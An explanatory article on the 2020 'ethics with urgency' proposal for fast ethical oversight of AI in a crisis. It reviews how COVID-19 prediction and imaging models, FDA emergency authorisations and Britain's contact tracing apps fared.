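# "Ethics with urgency": AI in the COVID-19 pandemic and the case for fast ethical oversight in a crisis

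## What is "ethics with urgency", and what prompted it?

"Ethics with urgency" is the proposal that, in an emergency, ethical assessment and oversight of artificial intelligence should move as fast as the crisis and not be suspended for lack of time. Four researchers at the University of Cambridge, Asaf Tzachor, Jess Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, made the proposal in *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*, a two-page commentary published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 22 June 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic was some months old, and hospitals and governments were installing AI tools within weeks.

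### What AI was for in 2020

Most of the AI used in the pandemic response made predictions from data. In *Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19*, a 2021 article in the medical journal BMJ, Cave, Whittlestone and colleagues describe AI as "increasingly powerful data driven algorithms". Such a program finds patterns in past records, such as lung scans with known diagnoses, and uses them to make predictions about a new patient or a new week. Symptom-checking chatbots also existed, but they were very different from the general-purpose assistants of a few years later.

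Researchers applied AI to many parts of the pandemic. *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Applications against COVID-19* (Bullock, Luccioni and colleagues, 2020) sorted the early work by scale. At the molecular scale, teams predicted the shapes of the virus's proteins and screened existing drugs against them. In the clinic, they used AI to read scans and forecast patients' outcomes, and at the scale of societies they projected case numbers and tracked the spread of misinformation. By 1 August 2020, over 1,000 of more than 30,000 coronavirus papers had an AI term in the title or abstract. Bullock and colleagues judged that few of the applications were mature enough to show operational impact, though some documents from that spring were more enthusiastic.

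Governments hoped AI would help at every stage of the pandemic. In a policy brief, *Using artificial intelligence to help combat COVID-19*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments, listed uses from early warning to monitoring the economic recovery, but cautioned that AI is "not a silver bullet". British plans were more concrete. In *The power of data in a pandemic*, Gould, Joshi and Tang (2020) announced on 28 March a COVID-19 data store for the National Health Service (NHS). They wrote that figures on beds, ventilators and staff sickness were kept in spreadsheets at separate organisations and quickly went out of date. The store would combine these figures and feed them into live dashboards, with help from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google, the data-analysis company Palantir and the London AI firm Faculty.

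Hospitals also wanted faster answers about individual patients. The BBC reported in *The groundbreaking way to search lungs for signs of Covid-19* that the Royal Bolton Hospital in England was using software from the Mumbai company Qure.ai to check every chest X-ray for signs of the disease, which helped staff decide whom to admit and whom to send home. On 20 April NHS Digital, the health service's data body, announced in *Trials begin of machine learning system to help hospitals* (2020) that it was testing a system to forecast demand for intensive care beds and ventilators. A University of Cambridge team had taken the underlying model from proof of concept to deployable tool in about two weeks. Van der Schaar, who led the team, wrote with Alaa and other colleagues in *How artificial intelligence and machine learning can help healthcare systems respond* (2020) that only intelligence drawn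 from a variety of data sources could make a rigorous response possible.

### Why speed and scale were a worry

Two weeks is very fast for software that hospitals will use to plan intensive care. Cave and colleagues describe how fast development leaves less time for testing, so more faults survive to launch, and wide deployment then exposes more people to each one. A mistaken model can harm patients in every hospital that installs it, whereas a doctor's mistaken hunch harms only that doctor's patients. The model's errors also often run in the same direction, so they do not cancel out.

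Leslie (2020), of the Alan Turing Institute in London, argued in *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation* that urgency was magnifying problems medical AI already had. One example was a commercial tool that American healthcare providers used to score patients' health risks. It used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care and so had lower costs, which led the tool to rate them as healthier than they were. At the same score, they tended to be far sicker than white patients. This error affected millions of people and arose without an emergency. Leslie feared a "double punch" in the pandemic, in which disadvantaged groups already hit harder by the virus would also be harmed by biased tools for managing it.

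Another shortcut was to reuse existing tools. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* warns that tools regulators had approved for one purpose might behave in ways the original checks never covered when hospitals used them for COVID-19. The University of Cambridge later described an example from outside medicine, in which the US prison system managed infection risk with an algorithm that was designed to predict reoffending and that researchers had shown to be racially biased.

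Trust was also a concern. Gould and colleagues had promised that openness would stay at the core of the NHS data store, that it would hold data for COVID-19 purposes only, and that it would close once the outbreak was contained. *Data in the time of Covid 19* (2020), published by Understanding Patient Data in the same month as the Cambridge commentary, reported that the contracts with the companies had only just been released, and only after a threat of legal action. The same was true of the data protection impact assessment (the document in which an organisation sets out the privacy risks of its plans). The complaint was about secrecy, not misuse of records, but the group thought the episode gave the impression that there was something to hide.

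### The three minimum elements

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of the two Cambridge institutes behind the commentary, published a summary the same day, *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020). It lists three things that ethics with urgency should include at a minimum.

Rapid foresight is a short, structured effort to anticipate how a system could cause harm before anyone deploys it. Cave and colleagues give an example of a problem it might catch. Some systems for prioritising hospital resources predict a patient's risk of dying from COVID-19. These systems don't account for any harm left out of their objective function, the mathematical statement of what they should optimise, so they may give low priority to a patient who is likely to survive but with months of disabling symptoms. An afternoon's discussion with a few doctors would probably reveal this problem,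 and would be much more useful before launch than after.

The next element is a set of processes for ensuring that systems behave as intended, which in practice means testing. Qure.ai had trained the Bolton software on more than 2.5 million chest X-rays, but only around 500 of them, about one in 5,000, came from confirmed COVID-19 cases. Another company, Behold.ai, told the BBC that its tool had correctly sorted the scans of 147 suspected patients into normal and abnormal more than 90% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether any patient did better as a result. Thomas Daniels, a respiratory specialist in Southampton, wanted randomised trials to find out. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, accepted that regulators might relax their rules so that hospitals could try new tools quickly, but he would not rely on a tool before proper vetting, and he thought the evidence would not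 be hard to get. His position is close to the Cambridge one, which is to speed up testing without skipping it.

Finally, CSER asks for ongoing, independent oversight. Oversight has to continue after launch because the disease, the patients and the uses of a system all change, and it has to be independent because people who answer to the builder or the buyer have reasons not to find problems. By contrast, Gould and colleagues promised that requests to access data in the NHS data store would go through a single review process controlled solely by NHS England, NHS Improvement and NHSX (the health service's digital unit), the same bodies that were running the store.

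These processes take time, and delay in a pandemic means more deaths. CSER answers that they could let new technologies "reap benefits more quickly, by strengthening public trust in their use". This is a stronger claim than saying that ethics is worth a delay. It requires oversight to produce trust, trust to produce adoption, and adoption to save more time than the oversight took.

### Ethics by design

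Whittlestone expanded on the proposal two days later in an interview with MIT Technology Review, published as *If AI is going to help us in a crisis* (Heaven, 2020), which calls it "ethics for urgency". She said AI was probably never going to play a huge role in this crisis, because machine-learning systems were not mature enough. Later assessments agree with her. *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics* cites French research which found that AI played only a subsidiary part in the pandemic response. The technology has since advanced a great deal. At a more recent World Health Organization forum, summarised in *Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making*, the technical potential was clear to all the speakers, and they stressed the need for tools that people can trust, audit and use in time.

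In 2020, a handful of hospitals were testing AI for diagnosis or for allocating resources. Whittlestone thought health services might have used such systems more widely, and eased the load on their staff, if designers had built ethics in from the start. Her clearest example was allocation, where somebody has to decide which patients should come first before software can rank them.

She called the remedy "ethics by design", which means treating ethical questions as part of building a system rather than as a check added afterwards. Engineers would learn to think through the consequences of their work as they do it. She also wanted technical experts at every level of decision-making about AI, because those in charge in industry and government do not always understand how it can go wrong. She told MIT Technology Review that this would not be easy, because a machine-learning researcher and a lawyer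 may mean quite different things by "privacy". She did not expect more ethics boards to help much.

Whittlestone wanted authorities to be open about how they use a machine-learning model, including which decisions it informs and whose health or livelihood they trade against whose. This concerned her at least as much as the more common complaint that nobody can see inside the model. A government could be open about its use of a model even when the model's workings are opaque, and she thought this was most needed in a crisis, when officials make such trade-offs in a hurry.

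Ethics by design is in some tension with the word "urgency", because building ethics into the design means doing most of the work before the emergency. Heaven asked her whether the proposal was simply a call to improve existing AI ethics, and she agreed that this was part of it.

### "Accelerated, but not abandoned"

The 2021 BMJ article that Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Stephen Cave and two others goes further in this direction. They want wide consultation, careful thought about impacts, and openness about goals and trade-offs. In a pandemic, they write, such processes should be "accelerated, but not abandoned". They organise the questions using four principles from biomedical ethics. This is practical because doctors already know the principles and nobody has to invent a framework during an outbreak.

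- **Beneficence** means doing good. Cave and colleagues warn that a vague promise to save lives can excuse almost anything, widespread facial recognition included, so those deploying a system should state whom it will benefit and how. Only then can anyone judge proportion. If a contact tracing app (a phone app that records encounters between users and warns those who were near an infected person) can work without a permanent store of location data, a small extra benefit may not justify building one.
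- **Non-maleficence** means avoiding harm. It covers the harms that an objective function leaves out, and also systems that work for some populations and fail for others because their developers had too little time to gather representative data.
- **Autonomy** means that people keep control of their own decisions. A diagnostic tool should show doctors its assumptions and its uncertainty, so that they can weigh its advice against their own judgement.
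- **Justice** concerns who gains and who loses. Researchers had built a model to diagnose COVID-19 from the sound of a cough, for use on smartphones. By one estimate only 41.5% of the world had a smartphone in 2019, so most people could neither use such an app nor supply the recordings that would make it work for people like them.

The principles do not settle hard cases, such as where the British contact tracing app should keep its data, a question on which reasonable people disagreed. Cave and colleagues offer a procedure rather than a checklist for resolving such cases. Before any crisis, governments should write down whom they will consult and how. When the crisis comes, officials follow the plan and publish their reasoning, and the public can hold them to both. This seems like the most useful idea in the article, because it explains how consultation could be quick if the slow part is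 done in advance.

Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Ethical Risks of Analyzing Crisis Events on Social Media*, apply the proposal to other emergencies. They consider software that scans posts during floods and earthquakes, when people reveal their location and distress while they are most vulnerable. They add that if the ethical risks are inevitable, developers must consider abandoning their idea. This qualifies the proposal's promise of speed, because a review that can reject a system will sometimes prevent its deployment.

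### The argument as premises

Cave and colleagues do not number their premises, but their article contains four:

1. Haste cuts testing, so systems built in a crisis have more undetected faults.
2. Scale multiplies errors, so each fault does more damage.
3. Adoption depends on trust, so a system that the public distrusts will deliver little.
4. Fast ethics is feasible, so there is an alternative to both delay and neglect.

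If all four claims hold, skipping ethics in an emergency is a bad choice even for someone who cares only about saving lives, but the claims need different kinds of evidence.

The prediction models of 2020 are the natural test of the premise about haste. Reviewers soon found serious flaws in them, but the flaws alone don't show that haste was to blame. Leslie cites a series of reviews, going back years before the pandemic, that found poor methods across clinical prediction research. If the models of 2019 were about as bad, haste was not the main cause, and faster ethics would address the wrong problem.

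The scale of AI's effects depends on how many tools reached patients and how many patients each one reached. A bad model that is published but never used does little direct harm. Bullock and colleagues found that few applications were mature, which limits both the harm and the benefit.

Contact tracing apps offer the best test of the link between trust and adoption, because they needed millions of volunteers. The test is to compare each app's uptake with what people believed about its safeguards, but compulsion distorts the comparison. Leslie notes that China's health code app was formally voluntary, but people needed it to enter shops and board public transport. It had roughly a billion users, whatever they thought of it. Hospital tools are difficult to test for a different reason: managers and doctors adopt them, and patients may never know the software is being used.

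To show that fast ethical oversight is feasible, we need cases in which reviewers finished within days or weeks and their review changed something. Quick approval of every proposal would not count. Nor would a good review that delayed a useful tool for months, because the claim is that oversight brings the benefits sooner, and the patients who went without the tool in the meantime must be counted.

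## Did the diagnostic and prediction tools built in haste work?

Most of the tools did not work, or nobody could tell whether they did. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) gathered the fullest evidence in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review they first published in April 2020 and updated until 2022. By then they had screened 126,978 titles and found 412 studies, which described 731 new models or new tests of existing ones. Of these, 125 were diagnostic and estimated whether a patient had COVID-19. The other 606 were prognostic and estimated outcomes such as death or the need for intensive care. The last update analysed only the prognostic models because virus tests had become easy to get.

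The reviewers rated each model for risk of bias, meaning here the likelihood that flaws in a study make the model's reported performance misleading. They rated 545 of the 606 models as high risk, 32 as unclear and 29 as low. A model rated high risk may still be good, but the study gives doctors little reason to believe it is, so a hospital has nearly as much reason not to install it as if it were known to be bad.

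### What the scores meant

Most of these studies reported a C index, which here is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The studies of patients with COVID-19 had a median of 0.81, and some reported a 1.

Small samples explain a lot of this. The median new model was developed on 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome it was meant to predict. A hospital record holds dozens of measurements per patient, and with only 74 such patients, some measurements will correlate with the outcome by chance. A model that learns these chance correlations scores well on the patients it was trained on and worse on patients at other hospitals. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect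 and prognosticate*, considered a sample adequate only if it had at least 20 patients with the outcome for every variable in the model, so 74 would support three variables.

Some teams made things worse by leaving out patients who had neither died nor recovered when the study ended. Others never checked calibration, which is whether 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. The C index can't detect poor calibration because it depends only on how a model ranks patients, and doubling every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. A hospital planning how many ventilators it will need relies on accurate risks, but only about a quarter of the 606 models came with a calibration plot.

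The remedy is external validation, which means testing a model on data from people or places not used to build it. The C index ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in the new models with a low risk of bias, and from 0.56 to 0.78 in the external validations by separate teams that also had a low risk of bias. The gap doesn't measure the effect of external validation, because the two ranges cover different models and the developers of the first group had also tested theirs on outside data. Carr's model, which predicts intensive care or death, comes closest to a fair comparison. It scored 0.79 in its developers' own external test, and a slightly different early version scored 0.78 in the independent one.

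All 22 low-risk independent validations came from a single study of 411 patients at one British centre, so they are a weak basis for ranking the models. NEWS2, a bedside score that predates the pandemic, also reached 0.78, though over a shorter period. A hospital that kept using NEWS2 instead of adopting any of the new models might therefore have lost very little.

A few models did perform adequately:

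| Model | What it predicts | People used to build it (number with the outcome) | C index at new centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCovid, men | Death with COVID-19, general population | 3,047,693 (1,867) | 0.93 |
| QCovid, women | Death with COVID-19, general population | 3,035,409 (2,517) | 0.93 |
| PRIEST | Death or organ support, emergency patients | 11,773 (2,440) | 0.80 |
| Carr | Intensive care or death, hospital patients | 1,276 (389) | 0.79 |
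| ISARIC4C Deterioration | Ventilatory support, critical care or death, hospital patients | 66,705 (28,140) | 0.77 |

Wynants and colleagues also approved of two other QCovid models, for hospital admission or death, and of a model by Xie. QCovid scores higher partly because it is easier to separate a healthy 25-year-old from a frail 85-year-old by risk than to separate two people who are both ill enough for a hospital bed. It also underestimated the danger for high-risk people until its developers recalibrated it. Most of these models used a lot of data, and the hospital models' scores are lower than those reported in the flawed studies. PRIEST is a points score built on NEWS2, and few people would call it AI.

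### Children, adults and chest scans

Roberts and colleagues reviewed research on a popular use of AI in the pandemic, reading chest X-rays and CT scans. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of the published review, the team found 2,212 studies, judged 62 good enough to review in detail, and concluded that none of the 62 models was of potential clinical use.

Some developers needed X-rays of people without COVID-19 for comparison and used a convenient public collection of pneumonia images from children aged one to five. Their COVID-19 images came from adults, so a model can score very well by telling children from adults and still be useless for detecting the disease. Roberts and colleagues found the children's images in 16 of the 61 papers in the preprint of their review, and the developers commonly did not mention the children's ages.

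In training, a model learns whatever features separate the two sets of images. A toddler's chest is smaller than an adult's and has a different shape, so the model can separate the sets by size and shape without detecting any sign of disease. The developers then test the model on images held back from the same two sets, where size and shape work just as well, and report an accuracy close to 100%. In an adult ward, every patient has an adult's chest, so the model can't use these features to identify who is infected and may well label everybody as infected.

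Maguolo and colleagues made the same point more starkly in an experiment that Roberts and colleagues cite. They removed the lungs from the images. Even without the lungs, a model could tell which public collection an image belonged to, scoring between 0.92 and nearly 1 on a scale read like the C index, and it scored 0.68 at diagnosing COVID-19.

External validation should catch such problems, but only 13 of the 61 papers attempted it, and in one of those 13 the developers unknowingly tested their model on images it had been trained on. People had merged public image collections and shared them under new names, which made it hard to know what they contained. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets".

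### What hospitals actually used

Journalist Elise Reuter contacted 80 American hospitals in early 2021 for *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*. Of the 26 that replied, 12 had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. None of the models hospitals had built themselves had clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, and most of the tools they had brought in from outside hadn't been through any regulatory review. Much of this was legal, because the FDA doesn't require clearance for some software that advises doctors.

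The best documented case is the Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 made by the electronic health records company Epic Systems. In March 2020 Michigan Medicine expected three times as many patients as it had beds. It planned a field hospital in an indoor running track and needed a way to choose which patients could safely go there. Epic had not designed the index for COVID-19, and no peer-reviewed research showed how well it worked. In May, Epic (2020) announced that 21 organisations were using the index for COVID-19 patients and that hospitals were finding it effective.

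Michigan's researchers tested the index on 392 COVID-19 admissions between March and May 2020 and published the results in 2021 as *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*. In 103 of those admissions, the patient died, went on a ventilator or needed intensive care. The index scored a respectable 0.79. At the threshold the researchers chose for high risk, 74% of the patients it flagged deteriorated, with a median warning of 24 hours. But it flagged only 39% of those who deteriorated, so a ward that relied on it would have had no such warning for more than 60 of the 103.

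The index was no better suited to the field hospital. About 90% of patients who stayed below a low-risk threshold never needed intensive care. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital's clinical intelligence committee, told Reuter that this wasn't enough to base a decision on. The surge never became severe enough for Michigan to have to make that decision.

Stanford moved more slowly. It built its own model, tested it on 159 COVID-19 patients and then checked it with a hospital group in Utah, which took several months. By the time the model was ready, cases were falling and Stanford shelved it. Duke Health and others declined to use such models at all, because conditions were changing and a model might no longer suit them a month or two later.

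### How the emergency rules changed the evidence

Some companies did go to the regulator, and the FDA already had a fast route for emergencies. Its guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), requires that the disease be serious, that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and that no adequate approved alternative be available. The evidence need only show that the product "may be effective", which the guidance describes as a lower standard than ordinary approval requires.

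CLEWICU, software from the Israeli company CLEW Medical, predicts which intensive care patients will need a breathing tube, or drugs to support their circulation, within eight hours. The FDA (2020) authorised it on 26 May based on past records and usability tests, and waived the usual manufacturing quality rules. According to the fact sheet for doctors, the FDA's *Emergency Use of the CLEWICU System During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), neither the training data nor the test data included any COVID-19 patients. The breathing-tube alert caught 53.7% of the patients who went on to need a tube, but only 4.7% of its alerts were correct, which is about 20 false alarms for each correct one.

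As safeguards, the authorisation required hospitals to give patients a fact sheet and report any harm, and it barred CLEW from advertising the software as safe or effective. Most hospitals in Reuter's survey, by contrast, did not tell patients when a model played a part in their care. A week after the authorisation, CLEW asked to correct its published performance figures, and the FDA (2020) accepted the corrections on 30 June. BioWorld reported that CLEW later obtained ordinary clearance for software that predicts failing circulation.

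Other companies obtained FDA emergency authorisation with better evidence. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool gains FDA emergency approval to help treat COVID-19 patients* describes a tool from Dascena, which ran a trial on 197 COVID-19 patients in five hospitals during the spring and received its authorisation on 24 September. Testing on COVID-19 patients was therefore feasible during the crisis, although the tool arrived four months after CLEWICU.

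The FDA also authorised an armband that looks for signs of abnormal blood clotting in people without symptoms. In a study of 467 people, it detected 98.6% of the 69 who were infected and correctly cleared 94.5% of the rest. Even at that accuracy, in a school where one person in 100 is infected, it would raise five or six false alarms for every real case.

In April 2020 the FDA also loosened its rules for imaging, letting manufacturers modify systems it had already cleared without seeking clearance again, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA relaxes imaging modification rules during COVID-19*. Citeline's *FDA Will Look Other Way If Manufacturers Modify Imaging Systems* adds that this covered image analysis software. In January 2021 the outgoing US administration used the emergency to argue for permanent change, proposing to exempt whole classes of device from review. The American College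 of Radiology's *Outgoing Administration Releases RFI on FDA 510(k) Exemptions* (2021) lists chest X-ray detection software among them. Roberts and colleagues had found nothing fit for use in a similar category. The next administration dropped the plan, as AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reported.

Emergency permissions can also outlast the emergency. The US public health emergency expired in May 2023, but the remaining device authorisations do not end until 26 December 2026, according to the FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*.

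### Who bears the errors

A model's average performance can hide poor performance for some of the people it is used on. *Does "AI" stand for augmenting inequality in the era of covid-19 healthcare?* (Leslie, Mazumder and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways this happens. Doctors' prejudices can enter their notes, and software trained on the notes will reproduce them. Hospitals with good digital records tend to serve richer areas, so poorer patients are missing from the data. If a disease appears differently in these patients, the model will detect it less often and they will wait longer for care. Design choices, such as which data to include, also matter. Skin colour affects the readings of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, and a model can't correct for this if nobody recorded skin colour.

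Studies of the Deterioration Index give mixed evidence on how much this mattered in practice. The Michigan researchers found no difference in its predictions by race or sex, and 43% of their patients were Black. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) covered 13,737 patients and found that the index performed worse for people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. With 392 admissions, the Michigan study had little chance of detecting a problem in so small a group. Stanford wanted to test its own model separately for African American and Hispanic patients but did not yet have enough of them. Testing a model's fairness across groups takes more data than testing its overall accuracy, and in the first months of an epidemic there is hardly enough data to test accuracy.

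### Ethical lapses or bad statistics?

A supporter of ethics with urgency could read this record as a list of problems that foresight would have caught. The children's X-rays fit that reading well, since anyone who asked whose chests were in the pictures would have found the flaw. Stanford Medicine's rules for allocating its first vaccines fit it too. They favoured administrators and doctors working remotely over most of the hospital's 1,300 residents, the junior doctors on the front line. The university blamed a "complex algorithm", but the rules involved no machine learning and contained no statistical error. People had written down the wrong priorities, and a short conversation with a few residents would probably have exposed the mistake.

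Bad statistics, however, explains far more of the failures among the 606 prognostic models. Wynants and colleagues found that 151 of them had adequate data and design and were flawed only in their analysis. A statistician would notice that a team had mishandled missing blood test results, but an ethics panel is unlikely to. Checklists for finding such errors existed before the pandemic.

Haste is also a weaker explanation than it first appears. Roberts and colleagues blame urgency for many of the unrepresentative datasets, and James Rudd, one of the review's senior authors, told the University of Cambridge that some publications were "no doubt rushed". But the last update of the Wynants review, whose search ran from July 2020 to February 2021, added about two thirds of the review's entries. The first panic was over by then, but the great majority of the work was still at high risk of bias.

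The two readings overlap, because CSER's minimum elements include making sure that systems behave as intended. But if ethics covers all testing, every statistical error becomes an ethical lapse and counts as support for the proposal. It is more useful to ask who would have caught each problem. For most of the published models, it would have been a statistician or a radiologist with access to more data. This also counts against the idea that built-in ethics alone would have let hospitals use such tools more widely.

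Statistics can establish that an alert misses 61% of the patients who deteriorate, but a hospital that wants to use it must still answer ethical questions, such as whether that miss rate is acceptable when beds are short and whether patients should be told. Michigan handled this about as well as anyone. It tested the tool it had on its own patients during the first wave and did not rely on it more than the results justified.

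### Validation since 2021

These results describe tools from 2020 and 2021. AI has improved enormously since then, so current systems may not make the same errors. Evidence that medical AI helps patients has grown much more slowly. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* summarizes the current situation in the United States in its title. Most of these devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, which may itself have little clinical evidence.

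The Deterioration Index, at least, has now been properly evaluated. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled figure of 0.79 from 542,983 hospital encounters, the same as Michigan's and almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own tests. Yet in one of the later studies, at a lower threshold that caught half of the deteriorating patients, only 6% of alerts were correct, compared with 74% at Michigan's threshold. Much of the gap arises because ordinary ward patients deteriorate less often than the COVID-19 patients of spring 2020 did. A hospital would therefore have to recheck how often its alerts are correct as an epidemic grows and fades, even if the model never changed.

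Generative AI makes that checking harder. *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics* warns that such systems can give significantly different answers depending on how the user words the question, so a hospital's tests of a model would need to include questions worded the way its staff word them.

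## What happened to privacy safeguards when contact tracing apps were rushed out?

The British government tried out its first contact tracing app in May 2020 with weak privacy safeguards, then launched a replacement with much stronger ones that September. Most contact tracing apps used little machine learning, but they became a test case in the debate about AI because governments wanted sensitive data from millions of people within weeks. A central record of who had met whom would also have been very useful for machine learning, so the choice of where to keep the data affected what AI could later do with it.

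### How the apps work

The two main designs start the same way. Suppose Ann and Ben, who are strangers, share a table on a train, and both have the app. Each phone sends out a code by Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects wireless headphones, and stores the codes it receives from phones nearby. The codes contain no names. The app uses signal strength to estimate how far apart the phones are. Britain's second app counted an encounter as close if it lasted 15 minutes or more at roughly two metres.

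Bluetooth wasn't designed to measure distance, so its distance estimates are rough. Simon Thompson, who managed the second app until October 2020, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that the app's algorithm scored about 0.85 on a scale that works like the C index, where 0.5 is no better than guessing (*Witness Statement of Simon Thompson*, 2025). His colleagues tuned the algorithm with Bayesian statistics, which was about the closest the app came to using machine learning.

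In a centralised design, Ann falls ill and chooses to report it in the app. Her phone uploads the codes it has collected, including Ben's, to a server run by the health authority. The server identifies Ben's phone from his code and sends it an alert. SCL's *The NHS contact tracing app* explains that the record of the match stays in the central database. The authority therefore knows that Ben's phone was near Ann's, although Ben has reported nothing. 4 Pump Court's *Contact tracing* points out that Ben can't delete the record.

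If many people upload their encounters, the authority can build a map of who meets whom. In Digital Health News' *Privacy risks of contact-tracing app exist ‘in theory’, cyber expert says* (2020), Ian Levy of the National Cyber Security Centre acknowledged that analysts can sometimes identify a few people from a large map like this. He thought the British app collected too little data for that. Identifying anyone would have required changes to the app and a lot of other data, which the NHS did not allow.

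In a decentralised design, Ann's phone uploads only its own codes, and the server sends them to every phone that has the app. Ben's phone compares them with the codes it has stored, finds a match and shows an alert. The authority learns which codes belonged to an infected person, but not that Ann and Ben met.

The drawback is that every phone now receives infected people's codes. *The NHSX contact tracing app*, a commentary from the IEA think tank, warns that users could probably work out which of their contacts was infectious. If Ben can find out when his phone received the matching code, and remembers who was sitting opposite him then, he has learned Ann's diagnosis even though they are strangers.

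*Privacy versus public health?* cites these weaknesses to argue that decentralised apps are not private by design. It compares centralised and decentralised apps by how likely a breach is and how severe it would be, and concludes that a centralised app may carry less ethical risk overall. This could be right where the health authority is honest and competent. But the comparison depends heavily on how likely a future government is to misuse the database, which nobody can estimate well.

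Governments disagreed too. In May 2020 the law firm Mayer Brown (2020) reported that Germany, Switzerland, Austria, Italy and Estonia favoured the decentralised design, and that the UK, France, Norway, Singapore and Australia had chosen the centralised one.

### Britain's two apps

The first contract for a British app, worth £500,000, dates from 11 March 2020, according to *COVID-19 Digital Contact Tracing UK*, a timeline by the research centre PETRAS. On 3 April a group of European researchers proposed a decentralised system called DP-3T. A week later Apple and Google announced they would build support for contact tracing into their phones' software.

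The next day, a member of the DP-3T group emailed NHSX to warn that its centralised app would presumably need a rewrite, because otherwise many people would have to keep their phones in their pockets with the screens on. Health Secretary Matt Hancock still announced the app on 12 April, and later that month Matthew Gould, who ran NHSX, told MPs that it was on course to be ready for the end of lockdown, as Medical Xpress (2020) reported.

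NHSX had some reasons to persist with a centralised design. Tests were scarce that spring, so the app had to rely on self-reported symptoms, and many people with a cough did not have COVID-19. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security, suggested to Digital Health News that the government might have chosen a centralised design because it lacked the tests to rule out false positives quickly. A central database would also have provided data for planning and research, and might have helped officials find people without symptoms who were infecting many others.

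On 4 May, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Gould and Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, who is responsible for data protection. Slaughter and May's *NHS COVID-19 app* quotes Denham as saying that she would have started with a decentralised system if she were designing one from scratch, but that a centralised system could have the same protections. Gould told the committee that NHSX would change designs if it needed to.

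Three days later everyone on the Isle of Wight, off England's south coast, got access to the app. The trial seems to have been popular. Thompson reports that 84% strongly supported a launch in the rest of the country, although there were privacy concerns to resolve. A preprint in July found that the island had controlled its epidemic better than other areas, but the data were not enough to establish that the app was the reason. The official evaluation, the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS COVID-19 app* (2021), is dated 8 April 2021, eleven months after the trial began.

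On 5 June Denham's office wrote to Gould about concerns that NHSX had still not adequately addressed, including that users could not properly exercise their legal right to see the data held about them. Gould and Thompson recommended switching to Apple and Google's system on 15 June. Hancock agreed on 18 June, ten weeks after the two companies had announced the system.

It is hard to tell how far privacy influenced the decision. In its submission to REF 2021, a national assessment for which British universities describe the impact of their own research, one university credited legal analysis and public debate with pressuring the government to abandon the app. The technical problems probably mattered more. In August, members of the original team told the deputy chief medical officer that they had solved these problems, which suggests that they blamed them for the decision to abandon the app.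 Sam Smith of the privacy group medConfidential told Digital Health News that NHSX had started reasonably in March, but that politicians committed themselves further to its approach when better options appeared.

The second app, which launched in England and Wales on 24 September, kept its record of encounters on users' phones. Thompson's team wanted people to use it every day, so it also showed the local level of risk, helped users book tests, counted down their days of isolation and let them check in to venues by scanning a poster. Users entered only the first part of their postcode. The UK government's *The NHS COVID-19 app* (2020), an impact assessment for the August trial, also lists the phone's make and model among the information users provided.

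### How the safeguards slipped

The clearest failure was that NHSX published its data protection impact assessment too late for outside experts to analyse it before the trial. On 29 April, 177 security and privacy researchers called on NHSX to publish it immediately, and Denham asked for it on 4 May. NHSX published it on 6 May, one day before the whole island could install the app. By 9 May a data rights expert had analysed it and found that the app fell short of data protection law in significant ways. That analysis took three days, so NHSX could have had it before the trial by publishing a week earlier.

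The regulator had also softened its tone. On 12 March, Denham's office said it would take account of the "compelling public interest in the current health emergency" when applying data protection law. But it soon became firmer. Within two months it had published questions for developers and expectations for contact tracing apps, and its letter in June was also firm.

Parliament had less success. The Joint Committee on Human Rights drafted a bill to regulate the use of contact tracing data, but the government rejected it on 21 May, with ministers holding that existing law was enough. *Covid 19 legal opinion*, written before the app's design was settled, had advised that a centralised system would interfere significantly more with privacy than a decentralised one, and so would need greater justification, backed by evidence that it would work. In its *Open letter* (2020) of 28 May, the Open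 Rights Group was still objecting to the more invasive data collection.

The bill mattered because of function creep, the use of data or a system for purposes other than the original one. With contact tracing, the obvious fear was that the police would use the data. Researchers who examined the first British app found that it stored unencrypted data on users' phones, and the law firm Bindmans' *Contact tracing app* warned that law enforcement agencies could use this data to determine when people had met. Levy's reassurance that the NHS did not allow identification is weak protection, since whoever sets such a policy can change it. A decentralised design protects people better because the authority never has the full record of encounters.

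Secrecy was less of a problem for the app than for the NHS data store, whose contracts came out only after a threat of legal action. NHSX published the first app's source code on 6 May, and PETRAS could trace several of the app's contracts through a public register. Publishing the code did some good, as security experts released a detailed analysis within two weeks. In the BBC's *Coronavirus* report on the flaws, Levy thanked them and promised fixes, but warned that these might take several releases.

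The app did not outlive the emergency, unlike some of the FDA's emergency authorisations. Thompson mentions a review by the data protection regulator that covers the app from design to decommissioning.

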